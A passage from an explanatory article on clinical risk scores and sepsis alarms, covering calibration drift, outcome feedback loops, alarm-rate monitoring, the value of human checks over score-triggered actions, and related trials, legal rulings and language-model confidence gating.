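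Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, and the patients who remained were sicker on average. Wong and colleagues say this can explain the higher share of patients with an alarm, but the drop in patient numbers alone can't explain the whole increase. Even if none of the 3,525 missing patients would have set off an alarm, their absence would have raised the share only from 9% to 14% and left the number of alarms at 953 a day. The other 410 daily alarms must have come from new patients with high scores, or from higher scores among the kinds of patient the hospitals already had.

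The study establishes that alarm volume drifted, but the researchers did not check which patients had sepsis, so we can't tell whether the alarms became less accurate or how many cases they missed. If the PPV was 12% beforehand, as in the Michigan validation study, and the number of true alarms did not fall, the PPV would have dropped to about 8% if all 410 extra alarms were false and risen to about 38% if all of them were true.

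In the University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*, Karandeep Singh says that nurses there found the number of alarms untenable, but the researchers had no data on how nurses responded, so they could not measure alarm fatigue. Wong and colleagues add that even correct alarms may have been of limited use, because hospitals had designed their response to sepsis around bacterial infections.

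### Drift over several years

Slow drift is harder to notice than a surge. Van Calster and colleagues report that EuroSCORE, the risk score for heart surgery patients, overestimated in-hospital deaths from the start of a study of 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland.

| | Average predicted mortality | Observed mortality | Observed/expected ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the study (2001) | 5.6% | 4.1% | 0.73 |
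| End of the study (2011) | 7.6% | 2.8% | 0.37 |

The AUROC varied between 0.79 and 0.85 with no steady decline, so anyone who monitored only the ranking would have seen no problem.

Predicted mortality rose while observed mortality fell. Patients became older and more of them had recently had a heart attack, which raised their scores. Meanwhile, anaesthesia, surgery and aftercare improved, and surgeons may have become more willing to operate on high-risk patients. By a rough calculation, correcting the final prediction of 7.6% for both the original overestimate and the fall in the base rate would lower it only to about 4%. The rest of the error remains because the odds correction assumes that survivors' scores stay the same, and they had risen.

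In *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury*, Davis, Lasko and colleagues (2017) built seven models from 2003 admissions to US Department of Veterans Affairs hospitals and tested them on each of the next nine years. All seven continued to rank patients about as well as before, but they increasingly overestimated risk. The rate of kidney injury fell from 7.7% to 6.2% over the period. By the odds correction, because of that fall alone, a patient with a displayed risk of 30% would have an actual risk of about 25%.

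The overestimate grew over time in the regression models but stayed small in the random forest (an average of many decision trees) and the neural network. Davis's related thesis, *Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models* (2017), found that the differences between the kidney models appeared when the links between predictors and outcome changed. Among her models for death within 30 days, random forests, neural networks and one penalized regression were less affected by a new mix of patients.

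By contrast, *From Logistic Regression to Foundation Models* describes a study of hospital readmissions in which logistic regression kept a calibration slope of about 1 on later patients, while the slopes for tree-based models were 0.88 to 0.93. Choosing one type of model over another therefore does not protect against drift.

A more recent study shows that alarm volume can change even when the base rate stays the same. Cabanillas Silva, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, trained models on older records from two German hospitals and ran them on later ones. At the community hospital, about 1.7% of patients had sepsis in both 2018 and 2021, and the AUROC stayed at about 0.96. But the share of stays with a sepsis alarm rose from 11.9% to 17.2%. Even if the alarm caught every case, its PPV was at most 14% in 2018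 and 10% in 2021.

The rise had begun by 2019, so the pandemic didn't start it. Cabanillas Silva and colleagues think it probably happened because patient records contained more observations each year, which would be a change in the data rather than in the patients. More data can't be the whole explanation, because records also grew at the other hospital, a heart and diabetes centre, where the sepsis alarm rate stayed at about 12.8%.

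The researchers found no significant change in net benefit and concluded that the models were as useful as before. That result depends heavily on the threshold. They set the sepsis alarm at a risk of 2.67%, where 36 false alarms cancel out one true alarm in the net benefit calculation. At the community hospital, the extra 531 alarms per 10,000 stays therefore lowered net benefit only as much as losing about 15 true alarms would, although nurses would have had 45% more alarms to answer.

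The study was also retrospective, so no one acted on the alarms. The hospital's diagnosis codes didn't record when sepsis began, and an alarm at any time during the stay counted as correct.

### When the alarm changes the outcome

On a live ward, staff act on the alarms, which makes drift much harder to measure. When staff treat a patient in time, the alarm looks false in the records. *Prognostic models will be victims of their own success, unless…* (Lenert, Matheny and Walsh, 2019) states in its abstract that the more effective a model and the treatment it prompts, the faster the model will appear to degrade.

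In the original example, with a base rate of 3%, 180 of the hospital's 1,344 alarms are true. If staff answer all of them and prevent half of the 180 bad outcomes, the hospital will record only the other 90. The PPV will appear to fall from 13.4% to 6.7% and the sensitivity from 60% to 43%, although the score is as accurate as before. Since 6.7% is below a p* of 10%, the hospital might conclude that the alarm does more harm than good and switch it off. Another 90 patients in every 10,000 would then have the bad outcome.

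In the preprint *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) simulated this effect with a published hospital model. They assumed that some flagged patients received extra treatment, which prevented some of their bad outcomes. The AUROC fell sharply as treatment became more frequent and more effective, even though the model never changed. In further simulations, when the alarm raised the probability of treatment by 16 percentage points, the observed PPV had a relative error of about 65% and the observed sensitivity had one of about 40%.

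They also derived a correction. In terms of counts, it is

true PPV = observed PPV + (outcomes prevented because of the alarm / number of alarms)

For the hypothetical hospital, this gives 6.7% + 90/1,344, or 13.4% again. The 90 is hard to find. Ansari and colleagues estimate it from how much more often patients have been treated since the alarm went live and how well the treatment works. Their estimate of the treatment's effect assumes that researchers have accounted for every factor that affects both who gets treated and who deteriorates, and no one can test that assumption. The method also works only for models that make one prediction per patient or visit, so it doesn't yet cover a sepsis score that recalculates every 15 minutes.

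Alarms can also create errors in the other direction, because an alarm can prompt the cultures and antibiotics that the Sepsis-3 definition requires (see the section on deployed scores). Suppose this happens to 90 of the hypothetical hospital's patients with false alarms, who then count as sepsis cases. They would offset the 90 prevented cases and bring the observed PPV back to 13.4%, even though 180 patients would be in the wrong category.

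A prediction can also cause the outcome it predicts. In *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025) imagine a model that helps decide who gets ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. Doctors don't offer it to patients whose predicted survival is below 10%. The model predicts 9% survival for patients with severe lung failure who have had a stem-cell transplant, so they don't get ECMO, and they die. When the developers retrain the model on these deaths, it predicts 0%. The model now seems more accurate, and nobody finds out whether ECMO would have saved some of the patients. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* shows that a harmful model can still have good discrimination after deployment, and that worse discrimination can be a sign of benefit.

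The cleanest solution is to withhold the alarm from a random group of patients and measure the score's accuracy in that group. Ansari and colleagues point out the ethical objection that these patients may be worse off without the alarm once it is part of normal care. Balcarcel and colleagues suggest randomly assigning whole units or hospitals to use the model or not. However, such trials take years, and patients and practice may change before the results come out.

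Another option is to predict what would happen to a patient with and without treatment. That would avoid mistaking a successful treatment for a prediction error, but it requires either trial data or the same untestable assumption about unmeasured factors. Adding past treatment to an ordinary model as a predictor can make things worse, because treated patients tend to be sicker and the model may learn to associate treatment with higher risk.

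### Monitoring a live alarm

*From Algorithm to Bedside* reports that most clinical AI tools in use are never systematically re-evaluated. Basic re-evaluation doesn't need advanced methods. It starts with the alarm rate, the number of alarms divided by the number of patients scored, which a hospital can calculate every day without waiting for patient outcomes. In the COVID-19 study, the number of alarms rose 43% even though there were far fewer patients, so the count alone would have understated the rise in the alarm rate.

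An alarm rate varies from day to day even if nothing has changed, so the hospital also needs control limits, which mark the range of normal variation. Feng, Phillips and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement*, recommend using control charts from industrial quality control. The simplest kind plots the rate over time and signals when it goes outside the limits, often set at three standard deviations from the average. A cumulative sum chart adds up deviations over time, which makes it better at detecting small, lasting shifts. Tighter limits detect a problem sooner but give more false signals, which can cause alarm fatigue in the people monitoring the chart.

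The average hospital in the COVID-19 study had about 290 patients in the week beginning 14 days after the first case. If the normal alarm rate was 9%, a simple chart of the daily rate would have an upper limit of about 14%. The average rate that week was 15%, so the chart might have given a warning about a week before the alarms were paused for Michigan's nurses. This is only a rough guide, because many patients stay in hospital for more than one day.

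Monitoring the alarm rate alone can miss a change in the base rate. Suppose the hospital whose base rate fell from 6% to 2% scores 1,000 patients a week. Its normal alarm rate is 14.9%, with control limits of about 11.5% and 18.3%. After the base rate falls, the alarm rate is 13.0%, which is still within those limits.

The observed/expected ratio would reveal the problem. For simplicity, this example gives every flagged patient a risk of 24.2% and everyone else 2.8%, the true rates before the change. The ratio should be 1, with weekly limits of roughly 0.64 and 1.36. After the change, the hospital expects 56 outcomes a week but observes about 20, a ratio of 0.36.

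A low ratio could also mean that the alarm is working. Davis, Walsh and Matheny saw a possible decline in the ratio for Vanderbilt's readmission score and said this might reflect either better care or worse calibration. Comparing flagged with unflagged patients can help separate these explanations because, as Ansari and colleagues show, the outcome rate among unflagged patients stays the same if the model affects care only through its alarms.

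| Observed/expected ratio | Flagged patients | Unflagged patients |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate falls from 6% to 2% | 0.38 | 0.33 |
| Staff prevent half of the flagged outcomes | 0.50 | 1.00 |

If the ratio is low among both flagged and unflagged patients, the base rate has probably fallen. If it is low only among flagged patients, staff may be preventing outcomes, although a score that overestimates high risks would produce the same pattern. The test fails if nurses can see scores below the threshold and act on them.

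Outcomes can take weeks to appear, so it also helps to monitor the score's input data, such as the average heart rate or the share of patients with a missing blood test. *Managing Data Shifts in Clinical AI* describes a 2025 study by Subasri and colleagues, which found that monitoring without outcome data, combined with updating the model, could maintain the model's performance. But input data can change without harming performance, so *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin et al., 2025) recommends testing separately for changes in the data and for worse performance.

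When a chart signals a problem, someone has to find its cause before correcting it. Feng and colleagues suggest working through possible changes in patients, equipment, treatment guidelines and software. A faulty data feed needs repair, while a stable fall in the base rate may need only an intercept correction. If the alarm is improving outcomes for flagged patients, recalibrating on those outcomes would lower the scores of the patients it helps.

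Researchers disagree more about when to update a model than about whether to update it. Jenkins, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models*, contrast QRISK, whose developers update it every year, with EuroSCORE, whose successor arrived 13 years after the original. They favour continuous monitoring, with updates either when monitoring shows a need or after every new batch of data. Davis, Lasko and colleagues also advise responding to rapid drift instead of relying only on annual or twice-yearly updates. With frequent updates, however, a patient whose condition is stable could get a different risk each time the model changes.

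Davis, Walsh and Matheny note that the licence for a commercial model may forbid a hospital from recalibrating it. The hospital's remaining options are to move the threshold, ask the vendor for an update or pause the alarm. Small hospitals may also have too few outcomes to tell drift from chance, and could pool their data with other hospitals.

Somebody also needs the authority to switch the alarm off quickly. Feng and colleagues propose a hospital unit for AI quality, including clinicians, statisticians and IT staff, that could suspend a model after a substantial loss of performance. At Michigan, nurses gave the first warning, so such a unit should have a way for staff to report problems as well as charts. It should also decide in advance what alarm rate or observed/expected ratio would justify a pause. When a pause begins, it should tell staff immediately, because a nurse who doesn't know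 the alarm is off may take its silence to mean that patients are safe.

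## When the score alone sets off the action

The Michigan nurses received too many sepsis alarms, but they could still decide what to do about each one. In some systems, the score alone sets off the action. To judge whether this is reasonable, a hospital has to work out what a human check would have added.

### What a second check adds

The hypothetical hospital's alarm sounds for 1,344 patients, of whom 180 are in trouble, so its PPV is 13.4%. Suppose a nurse examines each flagged patient before anything else happens. She recognises 90% of the patients in trouble and correctly clears 90% of the others, and her mistakes are unrelated to the score's. She passes on 162 true alarms and 116 false ones, which raises the PPV to 58%. By Bayes' rule, her examination's likelihood ratio of 9 (0.9 / 0.1) raises the odds that an alarm is true from 0.155 to 1.39.

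She also dismisses a tenth of the true alarms, or 18 patients. The score never flagged another 120, so the hospital now misses 138 of the 300 patients in trouble.

Whether that trade is worth making depends on p*, the risk above which a response does more good than harm. The table gives the net benefit per 10,000 patients for three kinds of response, with illustrative values of p*.

| Response | p* | Score alone | Score, then nurse |
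|---|---|---|---|
| A glance at the patient | 1% | 168 | 161 |
| An urgent assessment | 10% | 51 | 149 |
| A risky treatment | 50% | −984 | 46 |

When the action is a glance, the nurse's check makes things slightly worse, because a needless glance does almost no harm and missing a patient does a lot. When the action is the risky treatment, acting on the score alone would be far worse than having no alarm, but adding the check gives a small benefit. Acting with and without the check are equally good when p* is 1.7%, which is the risk among the 1,066 patients the nurse sends away, 18 of whom are in trouble. A check is worth having if the patients it screens out are at lower risk than p*.

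These figures leave out the cost of the nurse's time, which includes 1,344 examinations, and any harm from the delay.

### Checks that add less

The 90% figures have to hold among flagged patients, who are harder to tell apart than patients in general because most of the obviously well patients were not flagged.

As with the second test described earlier, the reviewer's errors also have to be independent of the score's. A misplaced sensor that raises the score will also mislead a reviewer who looks only at the chart, so she has to get new information, for example by talking to the patient or repeating the measurement.

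A reviewer can also defer to the score. Psychologists call this automation bias, the habit of accepting a computer's output without enough scrutiny. In the next table, the nurse accepts some alarms without checking them and checks the rest just as well as before.

| Alarms accepted without looking | True alarms passed on | False alarms passed on | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 162 | 116 | 58% |
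| 10% | 164 | 221 | 43% |
| 50% | 171 | 640 | 21% |
| All | 180 | 1,164 | 13.4% |

If a nurse accepts one alarm in ten without checking it, nearly twice as many false alarms get through. The same happens if she checks every alarm but repeats the score's error in one case in ten. A hospital's organisation chart doesn't show which of these rows applies, because a nurse signs off every alarm in all of them. The hospital could find out by adding some alarms known to be false and counting how many she stops.

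### The case for letting the score act

Acting on the score alone is fast. *A model-based cost-utility analysis of an automated notification system for deteriorating patients* considers hospitals that have an emergency team but still fail to rescue some ward patients, mostly because of problems in noticing the deterioration and calling the team. These hospitals relied on someone at the bedside to raise the alarm. An automatic call goes out even if the only nurse nearby is busy with another patient.

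*An electronic warning system helps reduce the time to diagnosis of sepsis* (Westphal, Pereira and colleagues, 2018) describes ten years of changes at one Brazilian hospital. The median time from triage to a diagnosis of sepsis fell from 19 hours 20 minutes to 12 hours 40 minutes when staff searched for cases by hand, and to 2 hours 10 minutes when the computer sent alerts to the hospital's telephone service. The study had no control group, and other things could have changed in ten years, but a drop of that size is hard to dismiss.

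It is evidence for an automatic alarm, though, not automatic treatment, because staff still responded to each alert and made the diagnosis. Whether a check takes too long depends on how much warning the score gives. If a score gives 12 hours' notice, a ten-minute chart review uses little of that time. The Houston emergency departments described earlier had a median warning of zero minutes, so any review there would have further delayed an already late alarm.

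Another advantage of a fixed threshold is that it treats identical records the same way at any time of day. A hospital can also test it on old records to count its errors before any patient depends on it. But a fixed rule repeats the same error for everyone it affects. At Mount Sinai, for example, the malnutrition score's overestimates were larger for women.

People who override a score often do worse than the score would have done. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied judges who decided whether to release defendants before trial and could depart from an algorithm's recommendation. When they did, 90% of the judges made less accurate decisions than the algorithm, and most of their overrides were no better than random. This is a serious objection to having whoever is on duty check the score. But the other 10% of judges did better than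 the algorithm, so an institution that measures its reviewers' accuracy could let the good ones override and restrict the rest. The judges were also predicting future conduct, whereas a nurse at the bedside is often checking a present fact, such as whether the sensor has fallen off.

### The case for a check

The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the classic example of a fact missing from a formula. The formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema tonight, as he does every week, but he has just broken his leg. Anyone who knows about the leg should ignore the formula. Hospital records leave out many such facts. A patient's pulse may be high because she has just climbed the stairs, and adjusting the threshold can't supply that fact. A nurse who saw her climb them knows the reason, but can't act on it if the score alone triggers the response.

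Defenders of formulas reply that people are too quick to see a case as an exception. If staff may override the score for any reason that seems good to them, they will do so too often, as most of the judges did. This is a reason to limit overrides to facts that the score does not use and that someone else can verify. It doesn't justify banning overrides, because some cases really are exceptions.

A second objection is that errors can go unnoticed. A nurse who answers a false alarm finds out within minutes that it was false, but if a gate refuses a patient a treatment or an applicant a loan, nobody learns what would have happened otherwise. The ECMO example in the previous section shows how such refusals can make the score look more accurate.

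Reviewing cases afterwards solves part of the problem. If the hypothetical hospital reviewed a random 100 of its 1,344 alarms, it would usually estimate the PPV at between 7% and 20%. That is imprecise, but enough to show that most of the actions were mistaken. Such an audit takes little effort and doesn't slow anything down. It protects later patients but doesn't help those already treated in error, and it works only if a reviewer can still tell what the right decision was.

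The person affected may also have no chance to object or point out a mistake in the record before the decision is made, and may never hear about it afterwards. Acting quickly and correcting mistakes on appeal is reasonable when the action is easy to undo and the person knows about it, but emergency treatment usually meets neither condition.

### Who received the alarm

Trials can show whether alarms help patients, but the major ones don't test a score as the sole trigger for action. In all the studies below, a clinician still decided on treatment. The studies differ in who saw the alarm first and what that person had to do.

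Kaiser Permanente's hospitals in Northern California put the most people between the score and the patient. *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In-Hospital Clinical Deterioration* (Escobar et al., 2020) evaluated the system at 19 of them. Every hour, a model calculated each ward patient's risk of deteriorating within the next 12 hours. It set off an alarm when the risk reached 8%, which produced about one new alarm a day for every 35 patients. Ward staff did not see the alarms. A specially trained nurse working remotely reviewed the chart and contacted a rapid-response nurse at the hospital, who had no patients of their own. The rapid-response nurse assessed the patient and called the physician. The remote nurse then followed the case to make sure staff carried out the agreed steps.

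The MetroHealth emergency department in Cleveland used a much simpler arrangement with version 1 of the Epic Sepsis Model. According to *Early Warning System for Timely Antibiotic Administration* (Tarabichi, 2021), the hospital first trained staff in a standard response to sepsis that involved pharmacists. It then split patients in half by the last digit of an internal number. When a patient in one group reached a score of 5, a flag appeared on the department's tracking board and the emergency pharmacist got a message. For the other group, the computer recorded the alarm silently. Staff saw the flag but not the score, which the hospital had decided not to display.

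In the SCREEN trial, which Arabi and colleagues ran in five Saudi hospitals, the alarm went straight to ward nurses and physicians. It used qSOFA, a simple score that counts three warning signs: fast breathing, low blood pressure and an altered mental state. The alarm went off when a patient had two of the three within 12 hours. Critical Care Reviews' *Electronic Sepsis Screening Among Patients Admitted to Hospital Wards* describes how wards switched from silent to visible alarms in a random order, five at a time, until all had switched (a stepped-wedge design).

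The table compares deaths in these three studies.

| | Deaths with alarm | Deaths without | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaiser Permanente, within 30 days of the alarm | 15.8% of 15,487 | 20.4% of 28,462 | Adjusted relative risk 0.84 (0.78–0.90) |
| MetroHealth, within 28 days | 6.0% of 285 | 9.9% of 313 | p = 0.077 |
| SCREEN, in hospital within 90 days | 3.2% of 29,442 | 3.1% of 30,613 | Adjusted relative risk 0.85 (0.77–0.93) |

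(The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals. The first two rows count only patients whose score set off an alarm, visible or silent, and the last row counts everyone on the wards.)

Kaiser Permanente's result looks the strongest, but the hospitals adopted the system at different times for mostly practical reasons, and only the first three did so in a random order. Escobar and his colleagues adjusted for trends over time and for how ill the patients were. Mortality hardly changed among patients who never set off an alarm (a relative risk of 0.97), so a general improvement in care is a less likely explanation for the fall in deaths. It is a more likely explanation for the fall in intensive-care admissions, which was 9% among patients with an alarm and 6% among those without one.

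The researchers could not find what had saved the patients, and they accept that a broad change in the hospitals' culture might have been responsible. Treatments and vital-sign measurements were much the same with and without the system. But patients with an alarm were less likely to die without a referral to palliative care, which suggests that staff did at least respond differently.

SCREEN's result depends almost entirely on statistical adjustment. The summary in Patient Safety Learning's *Electronic sepsis screening among patients admitted to hospital wards* (2024) reports significantly lower mortality with visible alarms, although the raw death rates were nearly equal. Wards switched to visible alarms and never switched back, so patients with visible alarms tended to come later, during the pandemic. Of these patients, 11.8% had COVID-19 at admission, compared with 5.2% of the others.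 The model in effect estimates that about 3.7% of the patients with visible alarms would have died without them. If the model is wrong about how mortality was changing over those months, the benefit could be much smaller.

The changes in treatment also look small for such a benefit. The trial's estimate of one death avoided for every 206 patients screened amounts to about 143 deaths avoided. Among the 4,299 patients with a visible alarm, about 330 more received intravenous fluids within 12 hours than the rate in the silent group would predict, and about 370 more received new antibiotics during their stay. To avoid 143 deaths, treatment would have to save more than one in three of these extra patients. The estimated benefit seems too large, even though those counts are unadjusted and staff may have helped in other ways, such as by watching flagged patients more closely.

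The same adjusted analysis found possible harms. With visible alarms, the odds of starting dialysis or a similar kidney treatment were 20% higher, the odds of an emergency resuscitation call were 24% higher, and the odds of infection with *Clostridioides difficile*, which often follows antibiotic use, were 30% higher. Anyone who accepts the adjusted result for deaths should take these results seriously too.

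### Confirmation, and alarms that did not help

At five US hospitals, a sepsis system called TREWS prompted clinicians to evaluate each alert and confirm or dismiss it. A 2022 study of 590,736 patients monitored by TREWS focused on 6,877 with sepsis whom the system had flagged before they received antibiotics. After adjustment for how ill the patients were, those whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours were less likely to die in hospital than those whose alert was not confirmed within that time.

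Every patient in the comparison had an alarm, so the study does not measure the effect of having one. A clinician may confirm an alert quickly because the case is straightforward or the ward is quiet, and either could improve the patient's chances. The study is therefore better evidence that a prompt response is associated with survival than that the confirmation step causes it.

Several alarms made little or no measurable difference. *Effectiveness of automated alerting system compared to usual care for the management of sepsis* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) includes a randomized trial by Downing and colleagues in which an alert for severe sepsis went to the physician and nurse of 1,123 patients on American wards, with no benefit. Escobar and his colleagues discuss two more studies. In a randomized trial, Kollef and colleagues sent deterioration alarms to a rapid-response team. Patients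 went home sooner, but deaths and intensive-care admissions did not change. Bedoya and colleagues automated NEWS and also found no change in either, and ward nurses largely ignored the alarm.

A trial of kidney alerts shows that an accurate alert does not necessarily improve patients' outcomes. Wilson and colleagues (2021) randomized 6,030 patients with acute kidney injury at six hospitals in the Yale New Haven system. A pop-up alerted clinicians to the injury and offered a set of orders for treating it. The alert used the standard definition of kidney injury, a rise in blood creatinine, so it detected injuries that had already happened, and very few of the alarms can have been false. Yet 21.3% of patients with the alert died, needed dialysis or got worse within two weeks, compared with 20.9% of those without it.

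At the two non-teaching hospitals, 15.6% of patients with the alert died, compared with 8.6% of those without. These hospitals supplied only about an eighth of the patients, and the researchers had no clear explanation for the difference. It may be a chance result in a subgroup, but even an accurate alarm can do harm by changing what doctors do.

### What the pooled studies add

*Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* (Kim, Ko and colleagues, 2024) combined 22 studies of 19,580 patients. In the 18 studies that reported deaths, the pooled relative risk of death with an alert system was 0.81 (0.71–0.91). Patients also received antibiotics and fluids sooner. Only one of the 22 studies, the MetroHealth trial, was randomized.

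Most of the others compared a period with the alert to one without it. Tarabichi warns that recorded sepsis mortality tends to fall over time anyway, partly because doctors diagnose more cases. An alert can speed this up. Suppose doctors diagnose sepsis in 1,000 patients in the year before an alert goes live, and 140 die, the 14% rate in the pooled studies. The next year, the alert leads doctors to diagnose 200 milder cases as well, and 6 of those patients die. Mortality falls to 146 in 1,200, or 12.2%, and the relative risk is 0.87 even though the alert hasn't saved anyone. This error is most likely in studies that chose their patients by diagnosis, as several of these did.

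Zhang and colleagues analyzed non-randomized studies and randomized trials separately. The relative risk of death was 0.69 (0.59–0.80) in 30 non-randomized studies and 0.85 (0.61–1.17) in six randomized trials with about 2,900 patients in total. The interval for the trials includes both a large benefit and moderate harm. The paper's headline figure of 0.71 comes from a Bayesian analysis that starts with the non-randomized result and updates it with the trials. Because the trials were small, they changed the estimate very little, so 0.71 retains most of any bias in the non-randomized studies.

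The same paper found a larger fall in deaths with machine-learning alarms (0.56) than with rule-based ones (0.73). The machine-learning figure comes from four studies, only one of which was randomized, with 142 patients. Hospitals that install a machine-learning alarm may also put more effort into sepsis in general.

### A mediocre score in a good workflow

MetroHealth's result stands out because the score was so ordinary. In a nine-month silent test among patients with a suspected infection, the alarm had a sensitivity of 89.5% and a specificity of 68.4% for death or a three-day stay in intensive care. Its positive likelihood ratio was therefore only 2.8. These figures imply a base rate of about 12%, which helped raise the PPV to 27%.

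In the trial reported in *Improving Timeliness of Antibiotic Administration* (Tarabichi, Cheng and colleagues, 2022), patients with a visible flag received antibiotics a median of 2.3 hours after arrival, compared with 3.0 hours for the others. Over the following 28 days, the patients with a visible flag spent a median of 24.1 days alive and out of hospital, compared with 22.5 for the others. They did not receive antibiotics or large volumes of fluid more often.

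Tarabichi argues that other researchers tested the score the wrong way. Case Western Reserve University quotes him as saying that recent studies "assessed how that score worked in isolation", which is not how a hospital would use it. He has a point, because the Michigan validation measured how well the score found sepsis on its own, while MetroHealth tested whether a team did better with the score than without it. A team can benefit from a weak signal if it arrives in time and someone is ready to act. In the silent test, 54% of alarms came before the patient had received antibiotics.

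Part of the gain came from faster delivery of antibiotics, not from prediction. Once a doctor had ordered them, patients with the flag received them in a median of 0.4 hours, compared with 0.7 hours without it. A pharmacist who already knows about the patient can prepare the drug sooner, whether or not the doctor needed the score to suspect sepsis. A nurse's phone call might have had the same effect. The flag and the pharmacist's message always came together, so the trial can't separate their effects.

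The trial was also small and took place in one department. Its difference in deaths could be due to chance, and the correlation between faster antibiotics and days out of hospital was weak (−0.18). The trial supports using a mediocre score to start a conversation among people who will examine the patient, but not giving antibiotics to everyone with a score of 5, since about three in four of the patients flagged in the silent test did not have the serious outcome.

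*Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* describes a system at Stanford Hospital in which an Epic Deterioration Index of 65 sends a patient's nurse and physician an alert with instructions to meet and go through a checklist. At that threshold, both the PPV and the sensitivity were about 20%. The score alone triggers the meeting, but the two clinicians decide on treatment, and each may know something about the patient that the other doesn't and that isn't in the record.

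A hospital could find out how much a better score adds by giving two groups of wards the same staff and response but different scores. Escobar and his colleagues also call for research that separates the model's effect from that of the care that follows. They note that a more accurate score may not improve outcomes if clinicians ignore it. Kaiser Permanente could spread the cost of its remote nurses over 21 hospitals, but a single hospital might do better to spend its money on staff than on a new model.

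### Fraud accusations in Michigan

Outside medicine, some institutions have removed the human decision. In October 2013, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency introduced MiDAS, a system that looked for fraud in benefit claims. Its rules worked as a sole trigger, although the system was largely rule-based and so is not an example of a badly calibrated risk score. If an employer's records disagreed with a claimant's, the system sent a questionnaire, often to an online account the person no longer used. If no satisfactory answer came back in time, it could find the person guilty of fraud. The agency then demanded the money back with a penalty of up to four times the amount, and could take the sum from wages and tax refunds.

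The state later reviewed the decisions made up to August 2015. About 85% of the roughly 40,000 decisions the system had made with no human involvement were wrong, compared with 44% of the roughly 22,600 in which staff had taken some part. The PPV was therefore about 15% without human involvement and 56% with it.

The gap is close to the one in the nurse example, but the agency did not assign cases to staff at random, so some of the gap may reflect easier or clearer cases. A check that leaves 44% of fraud findings wrong is also a poor one. The case is stronger evidence against the idea that appeals can replace a check. The system treated silence as evidence, and many people learned of the accusation only when the agency began taking their money, so they could not appeal in time to correct errors quickly.

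### When a score counts as the decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Companies could try to avoid this rule by having one firm calculate the score and another make the decision.

The EU Court of Justice considered a score used in this way in December 2023, in case C-634/21. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates the probability that a person will repay a debt and sells it to lenders. A woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA about her score. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method in general terms, but did not explain how it weighted her data, and said that the lenders made the decisions. A German court found that banks refused a loan in almost all cases where the score was too low. The EU court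 ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to make a contract.

The Court was concerned that people would otherwise lose protection, because the lender making the decision couldn't explain the score, and the agency that could explain it would claim to have decided nothing. The ruling does not ban credit scores. Article 22 allows automated decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. If the decision is based on contract or consent, the person can ask for human intervention and contest the result. A law that authorises such decisions must include suitable safeguards.

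The court considered how much weight the score carries in practice, not whether an employee signs the refusal. This is consistent with the last row of the earlier table: if a loan officer follows the score in every case, the check adds nothing to the PPV.

### Alarms that leave no time to check

US law uses a similar test for medical software. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, some decision-support software is not a medical device if health professionals can independently review the basis for its recommendations and do not have to rely primarily on them. In guidance issued in 2022 and revised in January 2026, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) says that software for time-critical decisions does not qualify for this exemption, because clinicians in an emergency may not have time for that review. The agency therefore regards alarms for life-threatening conditions such as sepsis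 as medical device functions.

This makes such alarms subject to FDA oversight, which can include a review of the evidence before they go on sale, but doesn't prohibit them. Urgency is the main argument for letting a score trigger action by itself, and the FDA treats it as a reason to examine the software in advance. The two positions are compatible, because if nobody will have time to check each alarm when it sounds, someone has to check beforehand how often the alarms will be wrong.

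## Reliability scores for AI outputs and how well they work

Advance checking matters just as much when a score decides what happens to a language model's output. These models write text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and some of it is false or harmful. A reliability score is a numerical estimate of how likely an output is to be correct or acceptable. A gate's coverage is the share of outputs it releases without human review.

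Unlike a high clinical risk score, a high value on most reliability scores means that the output is probably fine and the gate can release it. The equivalent of the PPV is the share of released answers that are correct, and the base rate is the share of all answers that are correct.

### Six kinds of score

The cheapest score comes from the model's own token probabilities. At each step the model assigns a probability to every token it could write next, and the usual score is the geometric mean over the N tokens of the answer:

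score = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(1/N)

The score is the geometric mean of the probabilities of an answer's tokens, so three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 give a score of 0.71. This measures how predictable the wording was, so a correct answer that has several natural phrasings can score low. The score also depends on which tokens it includes. *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (Alves and Vermeersch, 2026) tested a small model whose output contained an answer, an explanation and some formatting. The score separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.80 when it included only the answer's tokens, and 0.64 when it included all the tokens in the output. Many companies also hide token probabilities from their customers. *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification* (Sun, Sun and Geng, 2026) obtained them for only two of the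 nine models it tested.

Stated confidence can be used with any model, because the user just asks it to add a number to its answer. For yes-or-no questions, that number often needs converting to a probability of "yes", so a "no" with 95% confidence becomes 5%. Sun and colleagues think stated confidence has looked worse than it is partly because some studies skip this step.

A judge is a second model, or a second call to the same one, that reads the question and the answer and gives a probability that the answer is right. If the judge has the same gaps as the first model, it will tend to repeat its errors, like a second clinical test that uses the same vital signs. Typed-decision models, a recent alternative to the usual judge, return a probability without writing any text.

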